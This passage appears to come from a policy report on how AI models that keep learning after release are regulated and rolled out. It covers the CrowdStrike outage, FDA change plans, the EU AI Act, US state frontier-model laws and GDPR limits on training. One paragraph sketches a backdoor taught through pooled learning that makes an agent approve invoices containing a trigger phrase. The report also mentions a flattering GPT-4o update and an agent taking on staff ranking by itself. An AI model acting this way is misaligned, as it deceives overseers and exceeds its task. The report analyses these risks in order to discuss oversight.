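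This caused no trouble for more than four months. CrowdStrike's tests, and the first four patterns it sent to customers in March and April, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July the company sent two more patterns, and one required a specific match in that position. CrowdStrike's automated checker passed that pattern because the checker was also written for 21 values. When a sensor looked for the 21st, it read past the end of its list into memory it wasn't supposed to use, and Windows crashed.

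CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. It affected Windows machines that were online during those 78 minutes and running version 7.11 or later, including those kept one or two versions behind the latest. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran critical services, and the outage disrupted air travel and healthcare for several days.

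The damage took a little over an hour to spread. Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but it didn't repair the ones that had already crashed. About 99 per cent of sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the outage.

### Controls added after the outage

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault within days. On 25 July it added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. Two days later it began using a tool that compares the number of values before a new sensor version is built. It then extended staged rollouts to the content files.

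Customers also gained control over the files. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes settings that let a company update its test systems first, its employees' PCs later and its most important machines last. A customer can also pin the content to a particular version. The sensor can now detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into a safe mode.

These controls give customers much more protection without making the system slow. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a US House subcommittee that the company now treated content updates "as code", with tests and a staged release. He also said it had no plan to send them less often, because attackers move quickly. A company that sends 10 updates a day can't spend a month testing each one. Most customers who accept the normal schedule probably still get new content within hours or days, and a customer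 who pins the content to one version gives up some protection against the newest attacks.

### What the outage suggests about learning agents

CrowdStrike's customers controlled the part of the product that looked like software, but CrowdStrike sent them the part that looked like data without their approval. An accounting firm is in much the same position if it pins its model while the provider keeps changing the agent's instructions and notes.

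The outage shows how fast such a change can spread, but it is weaker evidence that an improvement could spread as far. One unreadable value was enough to crash any affected machine, regardless of its use. Advice on closing the books, however, has to suit each firm's suppliers, software and habits, so it may help some firms and confuse others.

CrowdStrike's files were also limited to functions already in the sensor. The July patterns used a category that customers had received months earlier in version 7.11, so a slower sensor release had to deliver the new ability before the faster file updates could use it. Written instructions for an AI agent have a similar limit. They can tell a model to check an invoice in a better order, but they won't enable it to follow a long chain of calculations if it can't already.

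Adapters could blur this distinction because they contain learned weights but are small enough to send like a content update. CrowdStrike included its own AI models in each sensor version, so customers could hold them back. A provider of accounting agents might treat adapters the same way. If it instead sent them out overnight as routine content, version pinning would do little to delay what the fleet learned, at least until a bad adapter caused enough trouble that customers demanded control over adapters too.

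CrowdStrike's customers also let the company learn from all of them. Its sensors send back records of suspicious activity, which the company uses, together with its analysts' work, to improve its AI models and write new patterns for every customer. The July file was meant to gather information about possible new attack methods. Companies that run critical services accept this arrangement, although many would presumably refuse to let an AI provider train on their business records.

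The difference is probably in what they give away. An airline that helps a bank recognize a new kind of attack loses nothing to a competitor, and the bank's experience protects the airline in return. The CrowdStrike example therefore supports pooling only for the parts of an agent's work that give a firm no competitive edge.

### Does AI spread at the speed of organizations?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader forecast in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the models themselves improve much faster. They distinguish improving AI methods from developing useful products, and both of these from the adoption of those products. Adoption, they argue, is limited by how quickly people, companies and institutions can change.

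Electricity is one of their main comparisons. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained fairly little at first, because they had arranged their machines around a central shaft the engine turned. The large gains came when they redesigned the factory so that each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work needed it. This took decades. Similarly, a firm that adds an AI agent to its existing accounts department may see little benefit until it changes who does what.

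Hosted models don't need to be installed, so updating them avoids most of the machine-by-machine work that slowed the Windows upgrade. Someone had to move each PC to Windows 11, but a provider can replace a model on its own servers and have every connected customer use the new one. Google's same-day switch of gemini-flash-latest and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update both worked this way. New models still need testing, and this method doesn't work for networks with no outside connection.

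Companies seem to take much longer to decide to use AI for the first time than to change models later. Employees at JPMorgan and Samsung waited a long time for approved AI tools, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. But JPMorgan's portal spread quickly once the bank launched it, and Microsoft moved standard customers to GPT-5.1 automatically when their older model was retired. These examples come from a few very large companies, so they can't establish an average.

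This distinction matters for a fleet-wide jump because the fleet includes only copies that are already running. Suppose 1,000 accounting firms use the agent and another 9,000 are considering it. Slow adoption by the 9,000 keeps the fleet small, but it doesn't stop the provider from improving the agent overnight at the 1,000 firms that already use it.

Those 1,000 firms could still delay the benefits by being slow to change how they work. If the agent suddenly becomes able to close the books alone, a cautious finance director may keep having two people check every entry for another year, and the firm's output would barely change. This would also slow Patel's version of an intelligence explosion, since an agent learns less about a job when people won't let it do the difficult parts.

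Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about why companies have changed so little. Patel blames the models' inability to build up experience, so he would expect firms to change much faster once that problem is solved. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that organizations would remain slow even then. The Windows figures favor their view a little, since firms waited years to upgrade PCs that could already run the new system. But Windows 11 is an imperfect comparison because it could not do an employee's job, and the quick growth of JPMorgan's portal suggests that a large company can move faster when its employees want the product and its security department has already approved it.

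## Rules for AI systems that change after approval

If an AI model is part of a medical device, the maker may need a regulator's permission before changing it, even if the hospital wants the update. The hospital can't end this delay itself, as it could by unpinning a version or installing a postponed Windows upgrade. Waiting for permission can also hold back software that could improve every week, so the United States and the European Union both let companies clear some future changes in advance.

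### Approving a medical device's future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a maker that later changes its device significantly may have to apply again. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes certain future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.

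The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their likely effects. Makers can include a plan in any of the FDA's three main kinds of application, including the one for the riskiest devices.

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that these plans may be especially useful for AI devices designed to evolve. The FDA published that version of the guidance in December 2024, and Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version to 18 August 2025. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the December version covered AI-enabled software in general, whereas the earlier draft had covered only machine learning. The FDA had barely altered the kinds of change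 it considered suitable for a plan.

### A plan for a surgical risk tool

Suppose a company sells software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of an operation. It expects to retrain the software every three months on newer patients. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain every three months on recent patients, using the same kinds of data and producing the same kind of score |
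| Method | Test each version on 10,000 patients it has not seen, including 2,000 aged over 75, and release it only if accuracy falls by no more than 1 percentage point in any age group |
| Likely effects | Better scores for older patients, but a risk that wrong scores lead surgeons to postpone operations |

If a new version passes, the company can send it to every hospital on the same day. But the plan wouldn't cover a version that also read chest scans or recommended drug doses, because the FDA would not have reviewed how the company meant to test those functions. A much better underlying model could therefore improve the risk scores quickly, but the company would have to submit another application to add new functions. This is an important limit on fleet-wide jumps in capability, since a large one would probably include tasks the old device couldn't do at all.

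The plan also has to specify which earlier version the company will compare each update with. If the company compares each version only with the previous one, accuracy for older patients could fall by 0.8 points every quarter. Each version would pass, but accuracy for these patients would be 3.2 points lower after a year. Comparing every version with the one the FDA first authorized would catch the decline at the second update.

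The FDA's outline doesn't seem to require a person to start each round of retraining, so a plan could in principle cover software that retrains and tests itself overnight. The FDA would still have to accept the limits and the automatic tests in advance. In this case, nightly retraining would add little because 30-day survival can't be confirmed until the 30 days have passed, so the newest training data would always be about a month old.

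### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses a similar approach for many more products. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for particular purposes in eight areas, among them employment, education and law enforcement. Before sale, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

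An AI system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The provider may not have to repeat every test, because EU product guidance lets it keep results for anything the change didn't affect.

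Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, covered it in the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Learning from users can qualify if the results stay within the limits the provider set. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad one presumably takes more work, but it leaves more room for later updates.

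In an example from CERRE, a retailer uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. It then starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, gives it their attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes candidates' videos. Together, these changes would probably be a substantial modification, and the retailer itself would take on the legal duties of a provider.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might lower the score needed to reach the shortlist, or retrain the system on the past year's applications, which could slightly shift how it treats different groups. Or the supplier might replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer, much more accurate one. This last case matters most for a fleet, because the same legal question could arise for every hiring tool built on the new model.

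CERRE wants the authorities to treat routine updates as ordinary maintenance and warns that a broad definition could discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or advised on the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from a narrow definition. But CERRE also acknowledges that many small changes could add up to a large one. It suggests that the authorities consider periodically reassessing all the changes together, which would address the kind of slow decline described for the surgical tool.

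### Learning from its own effects

Article 15(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs.

The surgical risk tool could easily develop this problem. Suppose patients with a certain heart condition have a 10 per cent chance of dying after ordinary care. The tool flags them, nurses watch them more closely, and only 4 per cent die. If the company retrains the tool on those records without accounting for the extra care, the tool will learn that the risk is 4 per cent. It may then stop flagging these patients, and more of them will die. Every record would be correct, so checking the data wouldn't reveal the problem. The company would have to record the care each patient received and include it in the training.

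An update can also affect systems that nobody has changed. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program's surgical risk score feeds into a second program that advises on anesthetic doses and a third that monitors patients on the ward. The ward program sounds fewer alarms for low-risk patients, so that staff don't start to ignore the alarms. If the maker of the first program recalibrates its scores, the ward program may apply the wrong alarm threshold. The update could fall within the maker's approved plan and still make the hospital's system as a whole less safe.

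Live experiments like Cursor's raise a separate problem. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, the Act allows real-world testing but requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE considers it unclear whether comparing two versions of a product already on sale counts as research or as deploying a modified system. Until the authorities settle this, a company would take a legal risk by running a loop like Cursor's on a European hiring tool.

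### When the EU rules take effect

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
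|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed purposes, such as hiring or education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by listed EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected. The amendments also allow the European Commission to remove duplicate requirements where a product safety law already gives equal protection. European rules on medical devices continue to apply during the postponement.

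Article 111 of the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to avoid major changes to old systems. A company that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could avoid the requirements as long as it makes only modest changes, but a much better version might bring the tool under the full rules.

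In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidance on what counts as a substantial modification. The timetable for the Act's high-risk rules is clearer. If an AI company solved continual learning in the summer of 2027, those rules would not delay its use in European hiring, because they would not yet apply. They would have only just taken effect by the time of Patel's late-2027 sketch.

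### Updates to general-purpose models

The accounting agent runs on a general-purpose model, which customers can use for many different tasks. The model's provider has separate duties under the AI Act but doesn't have to put the model through a conformity assessment. As CERRE notes, this means there is no approved purpose or performance level to judge an update against.

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model can become the legal provider of the modified model. According to CERRE, the Commission's 2025 guidelines make this depend on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for very large-scale harm). An adapter that teaches the agent one firm's invoice codes would probably change the model far too little to meet this test. A modified model that a company uses only internally is generally exempt from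 a provider's duties, with exceptions such as when the model poses systemic risk or is essential to a service the company sells.

How a customer uses a model can also bring it under the high-risk rules, even if the weights stay the same. A company that uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that filters job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE finds it less clear what happens when HR staff use an ordinary chatbot to summarize CVs or compare candidates' experience.

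Closing the books isn't one of the listed high-risk purposes, so the accounting agent could normally receive a better model without any of these checks. It might become high-risk if a finance director asked it to rank the firm's bookkeepers for promotion. An agent could also take on such a task by itself, perhaps while looking for ways to cut staff costs. CERRE thinks the Act handles this poorly, because the rules are written for systems whose purpose someone has deliberately chosen.

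### State rules on modified frontier models

California and New York regulate the most powerful general-purpose models directly. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

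The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) both cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Both laws count later training toward that total, so a model could cross the threshold through continual learning. If its original training took 8 × 10²⁵ calculations and it then used 10²³ a day to learn from its work, it would reach 10²⁶ after 200 days.

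A developer that releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York's original law did not require such a report and that the amended version follows California's law.

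| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| When the report is due | Before or at the same time as the release | Before or at the same time as the release |
| What counts as "substantially modified" | A large developer explains how it decides | A large developer explains how it decides |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state office accepts |
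| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

Neither law requires the state to approve the model. The developer can publish its report and release the update at the same time, so the only delay comes from assessing the risks and writing the report. Anthropic recommends similar AI transparency rules, under which developers would update their public documentation when they substantially modify a model, but it also wants the standards to be flexible and lightweight.

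The choice of threshold would matter much more for a model that changes constantly. A developer that released a new version every five hours, the pace Cursor reached with Composer, would release about 1,750 a year. It would be unlikely to write a full report on each one, but it could report whenever the model's test results had moved far enough from those in its last report. If a large developer materially changes its published safety framework, including its method for deciding when to report, it must publish the new text and explain the change within 30 days.

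The developer also has an incentive to set the threshold high, although both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In an early dispute over compliance, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if a developer breaks the law, but by then the model is already in use.

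### Patel's objection to checks before release

Patel thinks continual learning will remove the distinction between training, testing and release that many proposals for AI regulation rely on. If the shared model changes every day after millions of working sessions, a test result applies only to that day's version. He therefore considers it a mistake to fix a safety regime in law now. If governments do want to evaluate AI companies, he would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections to a single check before release.

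The objection is strong where a rule depends on one test of one version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to evaluations before deployment but treats the abilities found in a one-time test as a minimum, because users may find ways to get more out of the model. It also calls for a written explanation of why a model's risks are acceptable and when that reasoning might stop being valid. If a model had learned a great deal from its users, that could be a good reason to review the explanation.

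Existing law also depends less on frozen models than Patel suggests. An FDA plan covers a range of future versions, and Article 43(4) was written for systems that keep learning. California and New York ask large developers for summaries of the risks from internal use every three months by default, close to the schedule Patel proposes. However, developers write these summaries themselves, and a government inspector might look for things they missed or preferred to leave out.

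Periodic inspections can miss problems that come and go between them. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update lasted about four days. An inspector who tested the current model on one day in every 90 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of testing it during those four days. Inspecting saved copies of earlier versions would improve the chance of finding the fault, but only after people had used the faulty version. A check before each release might prevent the harm.

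Regulators could require both automatic tests and periodic audits. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on AI systems that handle personal data, recommends audits at deployment and periodically afterward, because updates and changes in the data can introduce new biases. It also stresses automatic tests and careful records of each version, so that a company can trace what changed and restore an earlier version if necessary. For a model that updates every night, this could mean automatic tests before each release and a more thorough inspection every few months.

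Neither kind of check would reliably catch deliberate sabotage. Patel warns that if a model pools what it learns from different users, one of them might teach it a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. An accounting agent might pass every test and still approve any invoice that contained a certain phrase. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase would be unlikely to find the backdoor by testing the model's answers, so the provider would also need to control what users could teach the model. Those controls might slow pooled learning even where the law doesn't.

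Waiting, as Patel recommends, also has a drawback. If governments write no rules until continual learning works, they may have to write them while the first fast-changing models are already in use. SB 53 is a compromise. It leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" largely to developers, and the National Law Review notes that California's technology department must review the law's main definitions every year. This makes the law easier to adapt, but it also gives AI companies considerable control over how often they have to report.

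### Which uses the rules slow

Approval rules slow updates most for regulated products and, once the EU rules take effect, for high-risk uses such as hiring. A provider in these areas can deliver an improvement quickly if it planned the change in advance and the new version stays within the agreed limits. An unexpected new ability is much more likely to require another application or assessment. The rules therefore delay large, surprising gains, such as a fleet-wide jump, more than small, predictable ones.

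Most office work faces no comparable barrier. The rules on frontier models require reports about the models underlying bookkeeping agents, but they don't require each accounting firm to get permission before using a new version. The same is largely true of coding, customer service and research inside an AI company. Other laws, particularly data protection law in Europe, can still delay a launch, and government agencies often require a security authorization.

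How soon a new model can be used depends more on the task than on the customer. A hospital's accounts department could start using a much better agent the day its provider released it, while the hospital's surgical risk tool stayed on its old model until the maker finished testing the replacement. If the new model could also read scans, the surgeons might wait much longer for that feature, even though the accounting agent used the same weights.

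## Privacy law and late AI launches in Europe

Bookkeeping software doesn't need a regulator's approval, but in Europe the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the names, salaries and bank details in an accounting firm's ledgers. The GDPR is the EU's main privacy law and applies to any information about an identifiable person. It is in force throughout the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The UK has kept very similar rules since leaving the EU.

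The GDPR has already delayed one large attempt to learn from users. Meta wanted to train its AI on Europeans' public posts in the summer of 2024 but had to wait almost a year.

### Meta's plan to train on public posts

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its language model on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Users would have until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. The privacy group noyb argued that the plan would break the GDPR, as Silicon Republic reported.

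On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being* reports that Meta said it was "disappointed" and that Facebook had 260.7 million users in the EU. The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, had also asked for a pause, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024).

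In September the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, for a formal opinion because it wanted one answer for the whole of Europe. The EDPB's opinion, issued in December, set out general criteria for judging AI training but did not rule on Meta's plan. Meta then revised its proposal, the regulators commented on it, and training began on 27 May 2025.

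The delay was 335 days, or 11 months, from the original date of 26 June 2024. The EDPB published its opinion slightly more than halfway through the delay. Another company with a similar plan could use the same opinion, so it might not have to wait as long.

According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta notified users again, gave them more time, and made the objection form easier to find and use. It also removed identifying details from the data, filtered the training data and the model's answers, and updated its risk assessments. The regulator required a report, due in October 2025, on how well these safeguards were working. Meta never planned to train on private posts, and users could keep a public post out of training by making it private.

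### The attempt to stop Meta in court

A German consumer group, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, tried to block the training. It sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April 2025 and on 12 May applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, four days before training began. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*, the judges found after a preliminary review that Meta had broken neither the GDPR nor the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

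Article 5(2)(b) of the DMA, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, limits how a platform may combine a person's data from different services without consent. Wojtas and Mecklenburg explain in *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA* that the case tested whether training on Facebook and Instagram data together would break this rule. The court decided that it would not, because Meta was not linking the two services' data about any particular user.

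Hamburg's privacy commissioner had also opened urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Training still started on schedule. The Cologne decision is final, as the law firm Loschelder (2025) notes, but it came from an urgent procedure and covered only data from Meta's own services.

Taylor Wessing considers the court's reasoning useful for any company that wants to train on user or customer data. But training on an accounting agent's sessions is harder to justify than training on public posts, because the sessions can include details such as a clerk's salary, which the clerk has not allowed strangers to read.

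### What the GDPR requires when a model learns from use

A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. For AI training, the main options are consent and legitimate interest. To rely on legitimate interest, the company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Those people can object to the use of their data. Meta relied on legitimate interest, and Varytimidou, a data protection lawyer, notes that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) confirmed that AI developers could use this basis.

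The legal basis a company relies on greatly affects how much data it can use, because most people ignore notices. Suppose 5 per cent of Facebook's 260.7 million EU users respond to a notice about AI training. If Meta needs consent and every respondent agrees, it can use the posts of about 13 million people. If it relies on legitimate interest, it can use the posts of about 248 million people even if every respondent objects.

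The GDPR's purpose limitation rule also restricts companies to using data for the purposes they gave when they collected it, or for compatible ones. An accounting firm collects its employees' bank details to pay them, and training an AI model for sale to other firms is a very different purpose. Meta had to update its assessment of whether training was compatible with its original reasons for holding users' posts. The EDPB's opinion gives little help here because it does not cover compatibility, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

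A company's duties depend on whether it is a controller or a processor. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data only on a controller's instructions. When the accounting agent pays a firm's staff, the firm is the controller and the AI provider is normally a processor. If the provider also uses the payroll data to improve the model it sells to all its customers, it is deciding the purpose itself, so it becomes a controller for that use.

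The provider then needs its own legal basis for the training, and the firm needs one for sharing the data. The firm can't settle this by ticking a box to allow training, because it can't waive its employees' rights for them. Siloed learning is easier to justify because the provider could train a private adapter at the firm's instruction and remain a processor, and the adapter would serve much the same purpose as the original records.

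### Erasing a person from a model

In many circumstances, people can ask a controller to erase their data. But a company can't reliably remove one employee's records from a model's weights the way it can delete a row from a payroll database. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that this makes the right to object "largely theoretical" once a model has learned from someone's data.

If a trained model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. But the EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people in the training data or extract their data by asking it questions.

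Continual learning would make erasure harder. Suppose the accounting model learned from an employee's records 200 nights ago and has trained every night since. To remove the records' influence completely, the provider might have to restore the version from before that night and repeat 200 rounds of training without them. Filtering the employee's name out of the model's answers, as Meta does with its output filters, would take much less work, but the information could still be in the weights. With siloed learning, the provider would have to rebuild only one firm's adapter.

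The EDPB also considered what happens if a company trains a model on data it had no right to use. A regulator can order corrective measures, which in a serious case could include deleting the model. An order against a shared model could affect every customer, even those whose own data were collected lawfully.

The opinion deals separately with developing a model and deploying it. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that development covers all the stages before deployment. A model that learns from its work would be in both phases at once, so the provider would have to justify training on each day's new data while the model was serving customers.

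### Changing the terms after collecting the data

An AI provider may hold years of records that it promised not to use for training. If someone solved continual learning, those records would become more valuable, and the provider could be tempted to change that promise.

On 13 February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned companies against a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms that lets them train AI on data they already have (quoted in Security Boulevard, *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024). Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) interprets the warning to mean that a company needs consent before it applies looser terms to existing data.

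The FTC based this on its earlier cases. About two decades before, it had charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading program, with changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data with other companies. Gateway had not told its customers or gotten their consent.

The FTC's warning was a blog post about existing law, so it didn't create a new rule. It also concerned consumers, whereas an accounting firm would rely mainly on its contract. The FTC's position also allows companies to change their terms openly. For example, Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms required existing users to make a choice.

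These limits would affect the start of pooled learning more than its later growth. A provider that had promised not to train on customer data could ask customers for permission and learn from their sessions from then on, but it might have to exclude older records. In Europe, purpose limitation could have a similar effect even if the provider announced the change prominently.

### The EU's proposed changes

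The European Commission has proposed adding provisions on AI training to the GDPR. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the data protection part is not yet in force.

Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's proposed Article 88c, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the latest draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, explicitly rejected the article. But on 21 October 2026 the Council backed a similar article.

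According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's version covers both developing and operating an AI system, so it would apply to a model that keeps learning after release. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could object to any use of their data for AI. A training set could contain sensitive data, such as health information, only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

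Another new article could help providers pool business data. If an accounting firm replaced the names in its ledger with codes and the AI provider had no way to identify the people, the ledger would no longer count as personal data for the provider. This wouldn't apply to a provider acting as the firm's processor, and it wouldn't protect the firm's trade secrets.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's main complaint was that the package protected trade secrets too weakly. Noyb called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Its political groups were still far apart in early October 2026 (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co.*), so the final text could look quite different. If the Council's version survived, companies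 would have a clearer legal basis for training, but they would still need safeguards like the ones Meta adopted.

### Products that reached Europe late

Several AI products have reached the EU weeks or months after their first release. The table shows the time from each product's first public launch anywhere to its launch in the EU, counting a launch even if it began with a limited group of users.

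| Product | First launch | EU launch | Lag | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 days | The Irish regulator wanted more information about privacy |
| Meta AI | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | 540 days | Regulation, including the dispute over training data |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone and iPad | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | The Digital Markets Act |
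| ChatGPT's expanded memory | 10 April 2025 | 9 May 2025 | 29 days | Extra reviews to meet local rules |
| Muse | 8 September 2026 | Not available by 3 December 2026 | At least 86 days | None reported |
| Dots for individual subscribers | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 64 days | None in the release notes |

The date for ChatGPT's memory is when OpenAI finished rolling it out in Europe, as LatestLY reported. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) gives Muse's launch date and notes that Dots reached European consumers before Muse did. But Europeans did not get the full product, since only US users could make purchases through Dots, according to *OpenAI Dots* (Schock, 2026).

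The median lag among the five products that have arrived is 114 days. Adding Muse would put the median between 100 and 134 days, however long Muse takes to arrive. The table includes only products that came late, so it overstates the usual lag for AI releases. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 worldwide on 7 August 2025, and it released GPT-6 in ChatGPT to paying users worldwide on a single day in October 2026. Both releases appear in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

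### Privacy law, competition law and company choice

Bard is the clearest case of a delay caused by privacy regulation. Google had planned to launch it in the EU in June 2023, but postponed after the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information. Yet Bard was available from the first day in the UK, which had very similar privacy rules. This suggests that the delay depended on how the Irish regulator handled the launch as well as on the law.

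In June 2024, Apple blamed the delay on the EU's competition law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It said the DMA's requirement to make its products work with other companies' products could force it to weaken their security. The DMA covers Apple's operating systems for the iPhone and iPad but not the one for the Mac, and EU customers could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac in October 2024. The GDPR applied to all three devices, so it can't explain why only the iPhone and iPad versions were delayed. Apple was also arguing with the Commission over the DMA at the time, so it had an interest in showing Europeans what they might lose because of the law.

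The dispute over training explains only part of Meta AI's delay. Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* (2024) reports that Meta put its European plans on hold after the Irish regulator raised concerns about training on European posts. By then, the assistant had already been available in the US for 261 days. It reached the EU two months before Meta began training on those posts, so Meta didn't need them to offer the product.

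Muse arrived in the UK on 24 November 2026, 77 days after its first launch (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.*). Before the UK launch, Meta revised its terms in talks with the country's competition and consumer regulator (Radar Digital, 2026, *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA*). The regulator did not say which clauses had changed. The UK terms make Meta responsible for more of the agent's mistakes than the US terms do (Bambridge, 2026, *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*). Consumer law can therefore affect a launch too, although Meta may have launched later in the UK only because it wanted to start with fewer countries.

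When OpenAI launched Dots, Business Premium accounts had access everywhere from the start, but individual Pro subscribers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK had to wait (Le Recul, *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous*, 2026). OpenAI had made the same distinction in June 2025 with connectors, which let ChatGPT search a user's files and email. Team, Enterprise and Edu customers got them worldwide, while individual subscribers in Europe did not.

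The GDPR is a plausible explanation. With a business account, the customer is normally the controller and takes on much of the legal responsibility, whereas OpenAI is the controller for an individual's account. But OpenAI didn't give this reason, and it could also have been short of computing power or wanted more time to test a consumer product.

EU law can also make a service available sooner in Europe. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July 2026, but only in the EEA, after the EU made Meta open WhatsApp to competing chatbots (The Decoder, *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*).

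### What a European delay would hold back

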